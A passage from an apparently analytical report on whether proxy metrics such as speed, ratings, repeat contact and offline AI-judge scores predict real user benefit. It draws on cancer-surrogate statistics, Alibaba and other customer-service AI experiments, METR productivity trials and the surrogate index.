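The worthless surrogate for lung cancer had a higher correlation than the perfect one for breast cancer. Chance can produce this result. If the screened group in one trial happens to contain fewer people with aggressive cancers, it will have both fewer advanced cancers and fewer deaths. Across many trials, these chance differences create a correlation that has nothing to do with screening. Random variation in the number of deaths also weakens the correlation for a perfect surrogate. Chance may have affected the schizophrenia analysis by investigator in the same way, since some of its groups were tiny.

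These results make the cancer record harder to interpret. Some of the 34 low correlations in Prasad's review may come from surrogates that work, and some of the higher ones may partly reflect chance. In these simulations, the fitted line was more informative than the correlation. For a 15% reduction in advanced cancers, the upper confidence limit for the risk of death, relative to no screening, was 0.93 with the perfect surrogate, which rules out screening having no effect on deaths, and 1.03 with the worthless one, which does not.

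The criticism applies most directly to simple correlations between estimated effects. The full version of the 2000 model separates real differences between trials from chance variation among patients, so it should be less vulnerable, but it needs patient-level data and many trials. When Buyse and colleagues tested it on simulated trials of ten patients each, with small differences between trials, the calculation succeeded in 98% of runs with 50 trials but only 44% of runs with ten trials.

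Sasieni and colleagues also describe a case in which a surrogate that fits earlier trials perfectly would still mislead. Suppose that several trials of the same screening test differ only in how many of the people invited attend. Deaths will fall in proportion to attendance, so attendance will look like an excellent surrogate. Now suppose that a new trial has high attendance, but screening prevents no deaths because the clinics are so overloaded that people with positive results wait months for a diagnosis. Predictions based on attendance would still show a large benefit.

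Sasieni and colleagues recommend testing each link in the causal chain separately. For screening, researchers would check whether cancers found early are less deadly, whether that also holds for the cancers the test can detect, and how long patients wait for treatment. Much of this evidence can come from hospital records and smaller studies, without waiting for dozens of trials. This is useful for any new type of treatment, because by the time there are enough trials to validate a surrogate, those trials will usually have shown whether the treatment works. The checks can still miss a harm that nobody thought to look for, so Sasieni and colleagues would also have each trial keep following its participants after it reports the surrogate result.

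## Field experiments that measured speed, ratings and repeat contact together

Experiments on AI in customer service rarely check whether users got a correct solution, so most can't test a proxy against user benefit the way cancer trials can test a surrogate against survival. But some large experiments recorded speed, ratings and repeat contact for the same group of agents, which allows a weaker test. If all three measures tracked user benefit closely, an assistant that clearly improved one would usually improve the others. If they move in different directions, at least one is a poor guide to user benefit, or each tracks a different part of it.

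### AI suggestions for human agents at Alibaba

Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping platform in China, receives about 400,000 requests a day for help with refunds, returns and other problems after a purchase. A chatbot answers first, and customers whose problem it doesn't resolve can move to a human agent. In 2023 Alibaba built an AI assistant for these agents. It suggests what the customer's problem is and how to solve it, and the agent can send the suggestion with one click, edit it or ignore it.

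*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment that Alibaba ran from 23 January to 19 February 2024. Alibaba gave the AI assistant to 2,895 customer service agents, chosen at random from 5,940 who were all in their first year in the job. The data cover 2.56 million chats, including chats from the four weeks before the experiment. Customers rated about 15% of the chats on a scale from 1 to 5. After 38% of chats, the customer came back about the same issue within three days.

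Agents with the assistant identified the customer's issue 7.9% faster and finished chats 1.1% faster, and their average rating rose by 0.042 points. These changes are small. The average chat lasted nearly eight minutes, so a 1.1% reduction saves about five seconds. The estimated effect on repeat contact was 0.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4 points on either side, so an improvement of more than about 0.4 points is unlikely.

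The effects were small partly because agents used the suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats. Ni and colleagues also scaled up the difference between the groups to estimate the effect of using the suggestions in every chat. Issue identification would be 27.6% faster and ratings would rise by 0.184 points. Repeat contact would still not change, although this estimate is less precise, with an interval of about 1.8 points on either side.

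The assistant had no effect on how likely customers were to rate a chat, so the higher ratings probably didn't come from a change in which customers left them. A better explanation is that the assistant improved the conversation but not its result. Alibaba's rules about what agents may offer stayed the same during the experiment. An agent with the assistant might explain sooner and more clearly why a refund is late, for example, but the refund wouldn't arrive any earlier.

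A smoother conversation still benefits users by saving them time and effort. Ni and colleagues argue that measures of resolution alone would miss this benefit. They also found that customers wrote shorter messages and uploaded fewer pictures when their agents used the assistant. This may mean that the agents needed less from customers, or that they decided with less evidence.

The averages also hide large differences between agents. Ni and colleagues divided the agents into five groups by their average rating before the experiment and estimated the effect of access to the assistant in each group.

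| Agents by earlier rating | Chats in which they used a suggestion | Time to identify the issue | Rating (points) | Repeat contact (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 39.3% | −6.4% | +0.812 | 0.0 |
| Second fifth | 25.3% | −10.4% | +0.185 | −0.1 |
| Middle fifth | 21.9% | −10.9% | +0.076 | −0.2 |
| Fourth fifth | 18.0% | −7.1% | −0.024 | −0.3 |
| Highest fifth | 18.3% | −3.9% | −0.283 | +0.9 |

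The change in rating was statistically significant in every group except the fourth, while the change in repeat contact was significant only in the highest group. The best-rated agents identified issues faster with the assistant, but their customers were less satisfied and came back more often. A company that tracked only the time to identify an issue would have recorded an improvement for these agents too.

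Ni and colleagues suggest that the assistant disrupted how the highest-rated agents worked. Agents on Taobao handle between two and three chats at once. If the highest-rated agents used the assistant in every chat, they would spend an estimated 26.9% more time away from a given chat and take 9.0% longer to reply. Their repeat contacts within ten minutes would rise by an estimated 3.5 percentage points, which is consistent with customers coming back because the agent had left something unfinished.

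The sizes of the rating effects are less certain than they appear in the table. Agents averaged only about 37 ratings each in the four weeks that determined their group. Some agents in the lowest group had probably just had a bad month, and some in the highest group had probably had a good one, so their ratings would have moved back towards the average even without the assistant. The published regression adjusts for changes over time that affect all agents, but lists no separate adjustment for each group. In the lowest group, the average rating of agents with the assistant rose by 0.80 points between the two periods, almost the same as the estimated effect of 0.81. This suggests that the estimate includes some of the movement back towards the average, and the estimated fall among the best agents may too. The rise in the best agents' repeat contacts is less likely to have this problem, because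 the groups were based on ratings. But the rise is small, and it was the only significant result for repeat contact among the five groups.

### An AI agent that handled chats itself

Alibaba tested a more ambitious system on Taobao from 15 to 31 August 2024. This AI agent talks to the customer directly and carries out the solution. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, in which Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of 647 customer service workers to work with the agent. The data cover 680,676 chats, including those from the two weeks before the experiment.

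The AI agent took on only standardised problems, which made up 5.8% of chats. A human worker supervised the agent in each of these chats and could take over. An algorithm alerted the worker if the customer seemed frustrated or the problem was beyond the agent's abilities. The same workers handled all other chats themselves. Workers in the control group handled both kinds of chat without the agent.

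| Effect of the AI agent | All chats | Eligible chats | Other chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat duration | −3.1% | −15.5% | −1.8% |
| Rating (points out of 5) | +0.055 (not significant) | −0.412 | +0.091 |
| Repeat contact within seven days (percentage points) | +0.3 (not significant) | +2.3 (not significant) | +0.2 (not significant) |

Wang and colleagues report a 16.8% reduction in chat duration for eligible chats, but that figure is the change in log duration, which corresponds to a 15.5% fall in duration.

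Ratings fell sharply in the chats that the AI agent handled, but a company that looked only at the first column would conclude that the agent made service faster without affecting quality. That column averages those few chats with the others, where ratings rose slightly. Workers with the AI agent switched away from their remaining chats less often, so they probably gave those customers more attention.

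The net effect on ratings depends on how many chats the AI agent handles. If both effects stayed the same size, the overall average would start to fall once eligible chats made up more than about 18% of the total. A company that expanded the system because the early averages looked harmless could therefore lower its overall ratings even if the AI agent performed as well as before.

The result for repeat contact in eligible chats is much less certain than in the experiment with AI suggestions. The interval runs from a fall of 0.6 percentage points to a rise of 5.2, so a substantial increase is quite possible. When Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with hourly instead of daily data, they found a statistically significant rise of 2.5 points. These results do not show that the AI agent solved problems as often as the human workers did.

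### Which of the AI agent's chats went badly

Wang and colleagues also divided the AI agent's chats by whether a human took over and why. They compared each chat with one handled by a worker in the control group, matched on 12 characteristics, including the type of problem and the tone of the customer's first message.

| What happened | Share of chats | Duration | Rating (points) | Repeat contact (percentage points) |
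|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI agent finished the chat alone | 35.0% | −48% | −0.858 | −0.6 |
| The algorithm detected a problem beyond the AI agent's abilities | 44.1% | +21% | −0.007 | +0.4 |
| The algorithm detected frustration | 8.6% | +50% | −0.928 | +6.0 |
| The human worker chose to take over | 12.3% | +10% | −0.524 | −3.2 |

Humans took over nearly two-thirds of the chats. When they did so because the problem was too hard for the AI agent, the chats took longer than the comparison chats, but customers were about as satisfied and no more likely to come back. The results were much worse when the customer was already frustrated. The algorithm tended to detect frustration late in the chat, and workers who took over sent these customers fewer messages (8.9 on average, against 10.0 when the problem was too hard) and offered less specific solutions.

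Workers who stepped in on their own initiative did so earlier. Repeat contact was 3.2 points lower in these chats, but the interval includes zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that early intervention helps. This is plausible, but workers may also have chosen chats they thought they could rescue.

This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because Alibaba didn't randomise which chats escalated. Matching accounts for how a chat began but not for what happened later. The analysis therefore compares the AI agent's most frustrated customers with what must have been a mixture of calm and frustrated customers in the control group. The 6-point rise in repeat contact probably overstates the harm the AI agent caused in those chats.

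The same problem makes the chats that the AI agent finished alone look better than they should, because the analysis leaves out the chats that visibly went wrong. Their ratings were still 0.86 points lower than those of the matched human chats. But they were a success by the measures companies usually use, since they took about half as long, no human had to step in and customers came back no more often.

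Because repeat contact didn't rise, Wang and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to how the AI agent communicates, not to whether it solves the problem. They may be right, but failures could also increase without raising the repeat rate if dissatisfied customers become less willing to try again. About 43% of chats in the experiment led to a repeat contact. If only customers with unsolved problems come back, and the share of them who do falls from 80% to 75%, the repeat rate would stay the same with three or four more failures per hundred chats.

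### What the Alibaba experiments imply for each proxy

The table compares the effect of giving human agents AI suggestions with the effect of the AI agent on the chats it was eligible to handle. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| | AI suggestions, January to February 2024 | AI agent, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote to the customer | A human, with optional suggestions | The AI agent, unless a human took over |
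| Chat duration | −1.1% | −15.5% |
| Rating (points) | +0.042 (0.007 to 0.077) | −0.412 (−0.635 to −0.189) |
| Repeat contact (percentage points) | 0.0 (−0.4 to 0.4), three days | +2.3 (−0.6 to 5.2), seven days |

Speed improved in both experiments, but ratings rose slightly in one and fell sharply in the other, which had the larger gain in speed. Knowing that an AI system shortened chats would not have helped anyone predict whether customers would like it. Shorter chats are a benefit if nothing else gets worse, but they are poor evidence of that.

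AI suggestions raised ratings without reducing repeat contact, so a company can't treat better ratings as evidence that it solves more problems. Ratings may still capture something that matters to users, such as the frustration of having to explain a problem four times before getting a refund. They are therefore more useful as a measure of how customers experienced the contact than of whether their problem was resolved.

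Repeat contact is harder to interpret because it hardly changed. The two systems may not have changed how many problems Alibaba solved. Alternatively, repeat contact on Taobao may depend mostly on things the AI systems couldn't affect, such as refund rules or how quickly sellers respond, in which case better answers might barely change it. The experiments can't distinguish these explanations. Alibaba uses repeat contact as a proxy for whether an issue was resolved, but neither analysis compared it with the later state of the customer's order or with an expert's judgement of the answer.

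Two experiments are also far too few to establish a trial-level association. Both took place on one platform, lasted less than a month and used AI models from 2023 or 2024. Current models are much more capable, so ratings could well fall less with them, or not at all.

Repeat contact does sometimes agree with better evidence. In T-Tech's test, described earlier, the new AI agent had less repeat contact than the scripted bot, and experts found errors in a smaller share of its interactions. T-Tech probably had more room for improvement than Alibaba, because its old bot made many mistakes, while Alibaba compared its AI systems with human workers who followed the same procedures.

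### More problems resolved per hour

Companies often describe the benefit of an AI assistant as higher productivity. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) provides the best-known estimate, finding that an AI assistant raised the number of problems customer support agents resolved per hour by 15%. The agents, most of whom were based in the Philippines, worked for a large company that sells business software. The assistant was based on OpenAI's GPT-3 and suggested replies in real time. Most agents who received it got it in the autumn of 2020 or the following winter.

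The data cover 5,172 agents, of whom 1,636 received the assistant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured how agents' results changed when they gained access and compared this with the change in other agents' results over the same period.

| Measure | Average before | Change with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Problems resolved per hour | 1.97 | +0.30 (15%) |
| Minutes per chat | 43 | −3.7 (8.5%) |
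| Chats per hour | 2.4 | +0.37 (about 15%) |
| Resolution rate | 82% | +1.3 percentage points (not significant) |
| Net promoter score | 80 | −0.12 points (negligible) |

Problems resolved per hour equal chats per hour multiplied by the resolution rate. If agents took on 0.37 more chats per hour and still resolved 82% of them, they would resolve about 0.30 more problems per hour, which is the whole measured gain. The assistant let agents serve more customers, partly by shortening chats and partly by making it easier to handle several at once. It didn't clearly make any one customer more likely to get a solution.

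The 15% rise in productivity therefore mainly benefited the company. Customers got chats that were 3.7 minutes shorter, and perhaps shorter queues, but their satisfaction didn't change. This is still a good result, because the company could have achieved the same speed by rushing customers, which would probably have lowered the resolution rate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also argue, cautiously, that faster service didn't lower the resolution rate on average.

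The evidence is weaker than evidence from a randomised experiment because managers decided which agents received the assistant and when. If they chose agents who were already improving, the estimate would be too high. To reduce this risk, Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis using the date when each agent's team first got access, and found similar effects on speed and a larger effect on problems resolved per hour. The company also ran a randomised pilot with about 50 agents, but the researchers couldn't identify the agents in its control group.

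As at Alibaba, the least skilled agents gained the most. The most skilled became slightly faster, but the quality of their chats declined slightly. Finding a similar decline at a different company, in a different kind of support, makes it more likely that the decline among Alibaba's best agents was at least partly real. Reporting only the average would hide the decline in both cases.

### Debt collection calls and repayment a year later

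Most customer service experiments stop measuring within days, so they can't detect later harm. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at a Chinese online lender that followed borrowers for much longer. The lender phoned borrowers who had missed a payment, using both human callers and an AI caller whose synthetic voice was easy to recognise as a machine's. The AI caller sorted borrowers' answers into seven categories and replied from a script, so it was far less flexible than a current voice agent.

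The lender randomly selected 10% of its larger cases in which a borrower had fallen behind for the second time. It randomly assigned half of these borrowers to receive AI calls from the second to the fifth day after the missed payment and human calls after that. The others received only human calls.

In the first call that borrowers answered, conversations with the AI caller averaged 28 seconds, 19 seconds less than those with a human. After adjusting for the time of day, the gap was 31 seconds. Borrowers who spoke to the AI caller were also 21 percentage points less likely to promise to pay and 18 points less likely to pay that day, though a customer service report would count the shorter calls as a large improvement in handle time.

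A promise to pay is itself a proxy for repayment, and it was a weaker predictor when the AI caller obtained it. Among borrowers who spoke to a human, those who promised to pay were 25 percentage points more likely to pay by the end of the day than those who didn't. For the AI caller, the difference was only 13 points. Promises therefore fall short of Prentice's criteria, because the type of caller still made a difference to repayment among borrowers with the same surrogate value. A lender that used its records of human calls to predict repayments from the number of promises would have overestimated how many the AI caller would bring in.

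This comparison has two weaknesses. Borrowers chose whether to make a promise, and the lender counted promises differently for the two kinds of caller. Human callers could count a promise to pay by the end of the next day, while the AI caller counted only promises to pay on the same day. The counting difference can't explain why promises to humans were more reliable, because it should have made them look less reliable on the day of the call.

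The size of the AI caller's disadvantage depended heavily on when the researchers measured it. The table shows the repayment gap between the two groups as a share of the overdue amount, adjusted for the cost of waiting.

| Days after the missed payment | Shortfall with the AI caller (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9 |
| 5 | 12 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 30 | 0.8 |
| 360 | 0.7 |

A report after five days would have made the AI caller look disastrous. Human callers then recovered most of the difference, so a report after 30 days would have described a minor loss. But the remaining gap hardly closed over the next 11 months, even though humans were by then calling both groups.

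The first calls also affected later behaviour that the lender wasn't trying to influence. Among borrowers who had another monthly payment due, 60% of those who had spoken only to humans missed it, and the rate was 2.3 percentage points higher among those first called by the AI. A year later, the difference was still 1.3 points. A complete record of repayments on the original debt would not have included this effect.

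Choi and colleagues considered whether any ineffective first call would have a lasting effect on repayment. Borrowers whose first call came at a weekend, or from an inexperienced human, also repaid less at first, but the difference disappeared within days. This suggests that being called by an AI had an effect of its own, perhaps because borrowers felt less obliged to a company that had a machine call them. The evidence isn't conclusive. Even inexperienced humans collected much more than the AI caller, so a first call from a human as ineffective as the AI might have reduced repayment for just as long.

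The lender left nearly all debts of 300 yuan (about $42) or less to the AI caller permanently. In a second comparison, Choi and colleagues compared debts just below this limit with debts just above it, which humans took over by the sixth day. The shortfall reached 9 percentage points after a month and was still about 5 points after a year. The limit should have little to do with the borrowers themselves, so the comparison is nearly as good as a randomized one, but it applies only to very small debts.

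All these outcomes measure the lender's benefit. Repaying quickly can spare borrowers late fees and a damaged credit record. But it can hurt them if they need the money for rent, or if the caller pressures them by contacting their parents or colleagues, as this lender's human callers sometimes did. The experiment is therefore good evidence of how results can change over a year, but it doesn't show which caller was better for borrowers.

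### When people misjudge how much AI helps them

A company could try to avoid these problems by asking users whether the AI helped. Software developers should be able to answer, since they know their work and can tell when a task is finished. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested whether they can in a randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI tools, and compared how long the tasks took.

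Bowley (2026) notes in *METR's developer productivity research* that the developers were 19% slower with AI but believed it had made them faster. Satisfaction surveys may also mislead, because customers usually know less about whether an answer is correct than these developers knew about their own code. But the trial was small, and it tested early 2025 tools on people who already knew their projects very well.

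AI tools have since improved, and METR's later results suggest a speedup instead of a slowdown. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that developers from the original trial now completed tasks in 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result is statistically significant, but METR thinks AI probably did speed developers up, and that the true effect could be much larger.

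METR couldn't measure the effect reliably because developers had become used to working with AI. Some refused to take part if they might have to work without it, and others held back tasks they expected AI to speed up. The experiment therefore missed many of the people and tasks for which AI was most useful. A similar bias could arise in a customer service experiment if the company let its support staff choose which chats to include.

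Time per task has also become harder to interpret. According to METR's February 2026 progress report, many developers now run AI agents on several tasks at once. If a developer finishes three tasks in two hours, dividing the time between them is somewhat arbitrary. Handle time has the same weakness when a support agent supervises several chats, and it is even less informative for an AI agent that can handle thousands at once.

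Without a reliable experiment, researchers must rely more on what people report. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had increased the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025 and twofold in March 2026. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed, gave lower estimates than any other group. After an early look at respondents' work, METR suspects that the highest estimates are exaggerated.

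Measures of output don't depend on perception, but they have other problems. Anthropic reported that its staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used economic models to estimate the effect on the total output of the company's researchers. In all the models, output more than doubled, but Kwa stressed that eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. The estimates also assume that each line of code is as good as before, which can't be checked from the amount of code alone. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusions.

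## Validating proxies with a company's own experiments

Companies usually test a new version of an AI agent offline before customers use it. They run it on stored or simulated conversations and have experts or an AI judge score its replies. Versions that score well may then enter an A/B test, which measures live metrics such as the self-service rate or tNPS. The offline score is a proxy for the live metric, which is itself a proxy for user benefit.

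A company needs separate evidence that its offline score predicts its live metric and that the live metric predicts user benefit. Even when both correlations are fairly strong, the offline score can be a poor guide to user benefit. Suppose that, across many changes to an agent, effects on the offline score have a correlation of 0.7 with effects on the live metric, which in turn have a correlation of 0.7 with effects on user benefit. If the offline score is linked to user benefit only through the live metric, the correlation between effects on the offline score and effects on user benefit is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from 0.49 − (1 − 0.49) = −0.02 to 1, so the offline score could be useless for predicting user benefit.

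Companies have far more experiments to learn from than medical researchers do. Online platforms with over 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026). Every A/B test already measures the live metric, so a company that keeps its offline scores can check how well they predicted the results.

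Linking the live metric to user benefit costs more, because someone has to check whether problems were solved in both groups of each test. By a standard calculation, each group needs about 900 checked cases to give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 80% to 85% in the share of problems solved. Twenty A/B tests would therefore need about 36,000 checks. These are cheap if a program can read the result from the customer's account, but having experts read the conversations would be very expensive.

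### The surrogate index

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes how to estimate a treatment's effect on a long-term outcome from several short-term measures. The method combines an experiment too recent to show the long-term outcome with older records of other people. An earlier version of the paper appeared as a working paper in 2019.

| | Treatment | Quick measures | Slow outcome |
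|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | Known | Known | Unknown |
| Past records | Unknown | Known | Known |

Researchers first use the past records to estimate the average slow outcome, Y, for people with given quick measures, S, and given background characteristics, X:

μ(s, x) = E[Y ∣ S = s, X = x]

The surrogate index is a prediction of the long-term outcome, calculated for everyone in the experiment. The estimated treatment effect is the average index in the treated group minus the average in the control group.

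In an invented example, a firm has a few thousand old cases in which it checked after 30 days whether the problem was solved. In those cases, problems were solved 30 percentage points more often when the chat closed without a human, and 25 points less often when the customer came back within three days. A new assistant raises closures without a human by 10 points and repeat contacts by 4 points. The index predicts that the share of problems solved will rise by 0.30 × 10 − 0.25 × 4 = 2 points. The weights come from the data, so nobody has to decide how many closures are worth one repeat contact.

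The estimate is correct under three assumptions. The first is unconfoundedness, which means that only the treatment explains the difference between the treated and control groups. Random assignment ensures this. The second is surrogacy, which is Prentice's fourth criterion applied to all the quick measures together. Among people with the same quick measures and background, the treatment must make no further difference to the slow outcome. The third is comparability, which means that the quick measures predict the slow outcome equally well in the experiment and in the past records.

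A company can't test surrogacy or comparability with these two data sets, because neither contains both the treatment and the slow outcome. Athey and colleagues give an example from online advertising. In records of informative adverts, people who click are more likely to buy. If a company then tests a clickbait advert, clicks will rise but interest in the product won't, so an index based on clicks will overestimate sales. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website to the index should reduce the error, because people tricked into clicking tend to leave quickly. Using several quick measures is therefore safer than using one, but they can still all miss the same harm, as the milder events did in CAST.

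Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme that had run randomised experiments in four places and followed participants for nine years. They hid the long-term results for Riverside and used the other three places, Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, as the past records, with the information about who had received the training removed. An index built from the first six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare data gave an estimate close to the programme's actual nine-year effect on employment in Riverside.

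The standard error was also 35% smaller than with the actual nine-year outcomes, a gain in precision equal to making the sample about 2.4 times as large. It was smaller because the index leaves out all the variation in later employment that the early data don't predict. But if the treatment affects some of that variation, the index also leaves out part of the effect, and the narrow confidence interval doesn't account for that error.

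This was a favourable test, because all four places ran the same programme in the same state. A new kind of training might have broken the link between early and later employment. Athey and colleagues therefore propose building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. A company would need a similar record for each type of change it makes to an AI agent.

### Tests on company experiments

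Some companies have compared early estimates with later results. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used a surrogate index to predict the effect of an intervention on a company's revenue over 18 months. After the first month, the predictions were indistinguishable from estimates based on the company's actual revenue.

A 21-month experiment at Pandora, an internet radio service, was less encouraging. Pandora varied the number of adverts listeners heard, so researchers could compare the true long-term effect with estimates from ordinary user records. Sigerson and colleagues report that many of these estimates were biased and some had the wrong sign, even after elaborate statistical adjustments. This is probably because people with more free time listen more now and also stay longer, so the records overstate how much extra listening improves retention. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental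 Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that such confounding can produce the surrogate paradox, with short-term engagement rising while long-term retention falls.

Companies can avoid this problem by learning from past experiments instead of user records. The simplest approach is to use the early effect on a metric to predict the later effect on the same metric. In 200 A/B tests at Netflix, the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. How much this means depends on how many tests had a clear effect. If 90% of them showed no clear effect at either date, the 5% of mismatches would be half of the tests that did show one.

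Sigerson and colleagues based their work on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that effects rarely change sign over time, but they named some exceptions, notably changes to content quality.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook ranked posts with fewer quality checks for some users | Impressions up about 0.4% after one month | Less activity after two years |
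| Facebook sent users only relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |

In all three cases, the version with better content looked worse at first. An update to a support agent also largely changes the quality of what users read, so the general rule that effects rarely change sign over time is less reassuring for these updates. The evidence for that rule is incomplete too, because most experiments end within weeks and companies usually stop the visibly bad ones early. As a result, companies know much less about how well early results predict harm than about how well they predict improvement.

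The workshop participants generally agreed that an index works well only for experiments of the same type. One described how a company can break its own proxy. Suppose past experiments show that people who are active seven days after a change also tend to be active after 60 days. If a team then sent everyone a notification every seven days, activity on day seven would rise but would no longer predict activity on day 60.

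The outcomes in these tests were revenue, retention and activity, which measure benefit to the company. To apply the same method to user benefit, a company would need past experiments in which someone checked whether users' problems were solved.

### When an offline score is enough

In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026), who works at Spotify, applies the medical methods to offline scores to ask when a company can release a change to an AI system without an A/B test. A company deciding whether to release a new prompt needs to know whether a rise in the offline score predicts a rise in the live metric. The usual evidence, that an AI judge agrees with human experts about individual replies, does not show this.

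Each product change therefore serves as a trial, with an effect on the offline score and an effect on the live metric. Trial-level R² measures how closely these two effects are related across many changes. Schultzberg's running example is a support agent. Its offline score is the share of replies an AI judge marks correct, and its live metric is the share of problems resolved without a handoff or a repeat contact within seven days. All figures for this agent are hypothetical.

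The company has records of 200 past changes, but the effects measured in the offline test and the A/B tests both contain measurement error, because the offline test uses a limited number of cases and each A/B test has a limited number of users.

| | Offline score | Live metric |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of true effects | 2 points | 0.3 points |
| Typical measurement error | 1 point | 0.3 points |
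| Share of observed variance that is real | 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8 | 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.5 |

If the true R² is 0.6, the company will observe only about 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. It might then abandon a useful offline test because its A/B tests were too small. Schultzberg corrects for this by subtracting the known error variance before calculating R². In simulations with 200 changes, this removed most of the bias, although individual estimates could still be far from the true value.

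The correction works only if the two errors are unrelated, which is plausible when the offline test uses stored cases and the A/B test uses live ones. If the company calculates both effects from the same conversations, a lucky group of users can raise both, as chance did in the screening trials Sasieni and colleagues simulated. In one of Schultzberg's simulations, strongly related errors made a true R² of 0.60 look like 0.98. Sigerson and colleagues describe a simple solution, which is to split each experiment's users at random and measure the proxy in one half and the outcome in the other.

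### The rule for releasing a change

With the corrected figures, the company can predict the live effect of a new change from its offline gain. In the example, the average change raises the offline score by 0.5 points and the live metric by 0.05 points, and the prediction is

predicted live effect = 0.05 + 0.093 × (offline gain − 0.5)

The actual effect varies around this prediction with a standard deviation of about 0.22 points. Suppose the company will release a change without a live experiment only if the risk that it does not improve the live metric is at most 10%. The predicted effect must then be at least 0.28 points, which is 1.28 standard deviations above zero. That requires an offline gain of at least 2.94 points, a minimum called the surrogate threshold effect. A similar calculation gives the offline gain below which the company can drop a change.

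| Offline result | Decision | Share of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of 2.94 points or more | Ship without an A/B test | 14% |
| Anything in between | Run an A/B test | 80% |
| Loss of 3.02 points or more | Drop | 6% |

Even with an R² of 0.6, which is higher than in about half of the cancer analyses in Prasad's review, the company has to test four-fifths of its changes. With an R² of 0.3, the threshold rises to 4.84 points and about 97% of changes need a test. Offline scores at this level can replace few tests, but they are useful for choosing what to test first.

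The rule also assumes that the company knows its figures exactly and that effects follow a normal distribution. Schultzberg simulated companies that aimed for a 5% risk but had to estimate the figures from 200 past changes. Their average risk was below 5%, but for 13% of the companies it exceeded 5%. The rule did much worse when the changes were a hidden mixture of two kinds. In that simulation, the company estimated R² almost correctly, but 26% of the changes it shipped failed to improve the live metric, when the rule should have kept that share to at most 10%.

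### A biased judge, mixed changes and unseen drift

An AI judge's mistakes do little harm if it makes them equally often for the old and new versions. The offline gain then shrinks by a constant factor, which the company can correct for. But if the judge is slightly harsher on the new version, perhaps because of its style, a real gain can look like a loss. In Schultzberg's example, the new version actually gives 2 points more correct replies.

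| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct replies | 63% | 65% |
| Correct replies that the judge passes | 90% | 87% |
| Incorrect replies that the judge passes | 5% | 5% |
| All replies that the judge passes | 58.55% | 58.30% |

The judge's results show a loss of 0.25 points. Running more cases would only make the company more confident in the wrong answer. To find the bias, the company needs human experts to label replies from both versions so it can compare the judge's accuracy on each. Validating the judge only on the old version would miss the bias.

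Pooling different kinds of change can make a useless offline score look valid. Suppose a company's model upgrades raise both the offline score and the live metric by 3 points on average, while its prompt edits lower both by 3. Within each kind, effects vary with a standard deviation of 1, and the offline effect is unrelated to the live one. R² is then 0 for upgrades and 0 for prompt edits, but 0.81 for all changes together. The offline score can separate upgrades from prompt edits, which the company can already tell apart, but it can't identify the better of two prompts. Schultzberg recommends that companies define the kinds of change before estimating R² and never pool them.

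The rule can also hide a decline in the offline score's reliability, because the company stops collecting live results for the changes it ships untested. Schultzberg simulated a company whose developers learn to raise the offline score in ways that don't help users. Starting in the seventh period, the changes with the largest offline gains bring smaller live gains and eventually losses. About 31% of the changes the company ships untested then fail to improve the live metric. The company still runs A/B tests on changes with moderate offline scores, but the results look almost normal, and monitoring them detected the problem in only 1.7% of simulations.

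The solution is to run audit experiments, which are A/B tests on a random sample of the changes that the company would otherwise ship without one. When the simulated company audited 40% of these changes, it detected the problem in 96% of simulations, typically three or four periods after the problem began. The sample must be random because developers could otherwise avoid auditing doubtful changes. The audits detect drift only in the link between the offline score and the live metric, so they won't reveal if the live metric itself stops tracking user benefit.

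### A trial run on headlines

Schultzberg also applied the method to real data from Upworthy, a media site that tested different headlines for the same article on its readers. An AI model rated how clearly each headline conveyed what readers would get, and the live metric was the share of readers who clicked. Across 183 headline changes, the corrected R² was 0.023. To ship untested, a new headline would have had to gain 134 points on a 100-point scale, so the rule correctly sent every change to an A/B test.

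Measurement error doesn't explain this result, since about 93% of the variance in the offline effects and 74% in the live ones was real. The more likely reason is that clearer headlines don't always get more clicks. A headline that withholds the point of the story may attract more than one that reveals it. If readers are better off with clear headlines, the AI rating could even be a better measure of user benefit than clicks. The weak relationship doesn't establish which of the two is the better proxy, and it provides little evidence about offline scores for customer service.

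### Nubank's customer service agents

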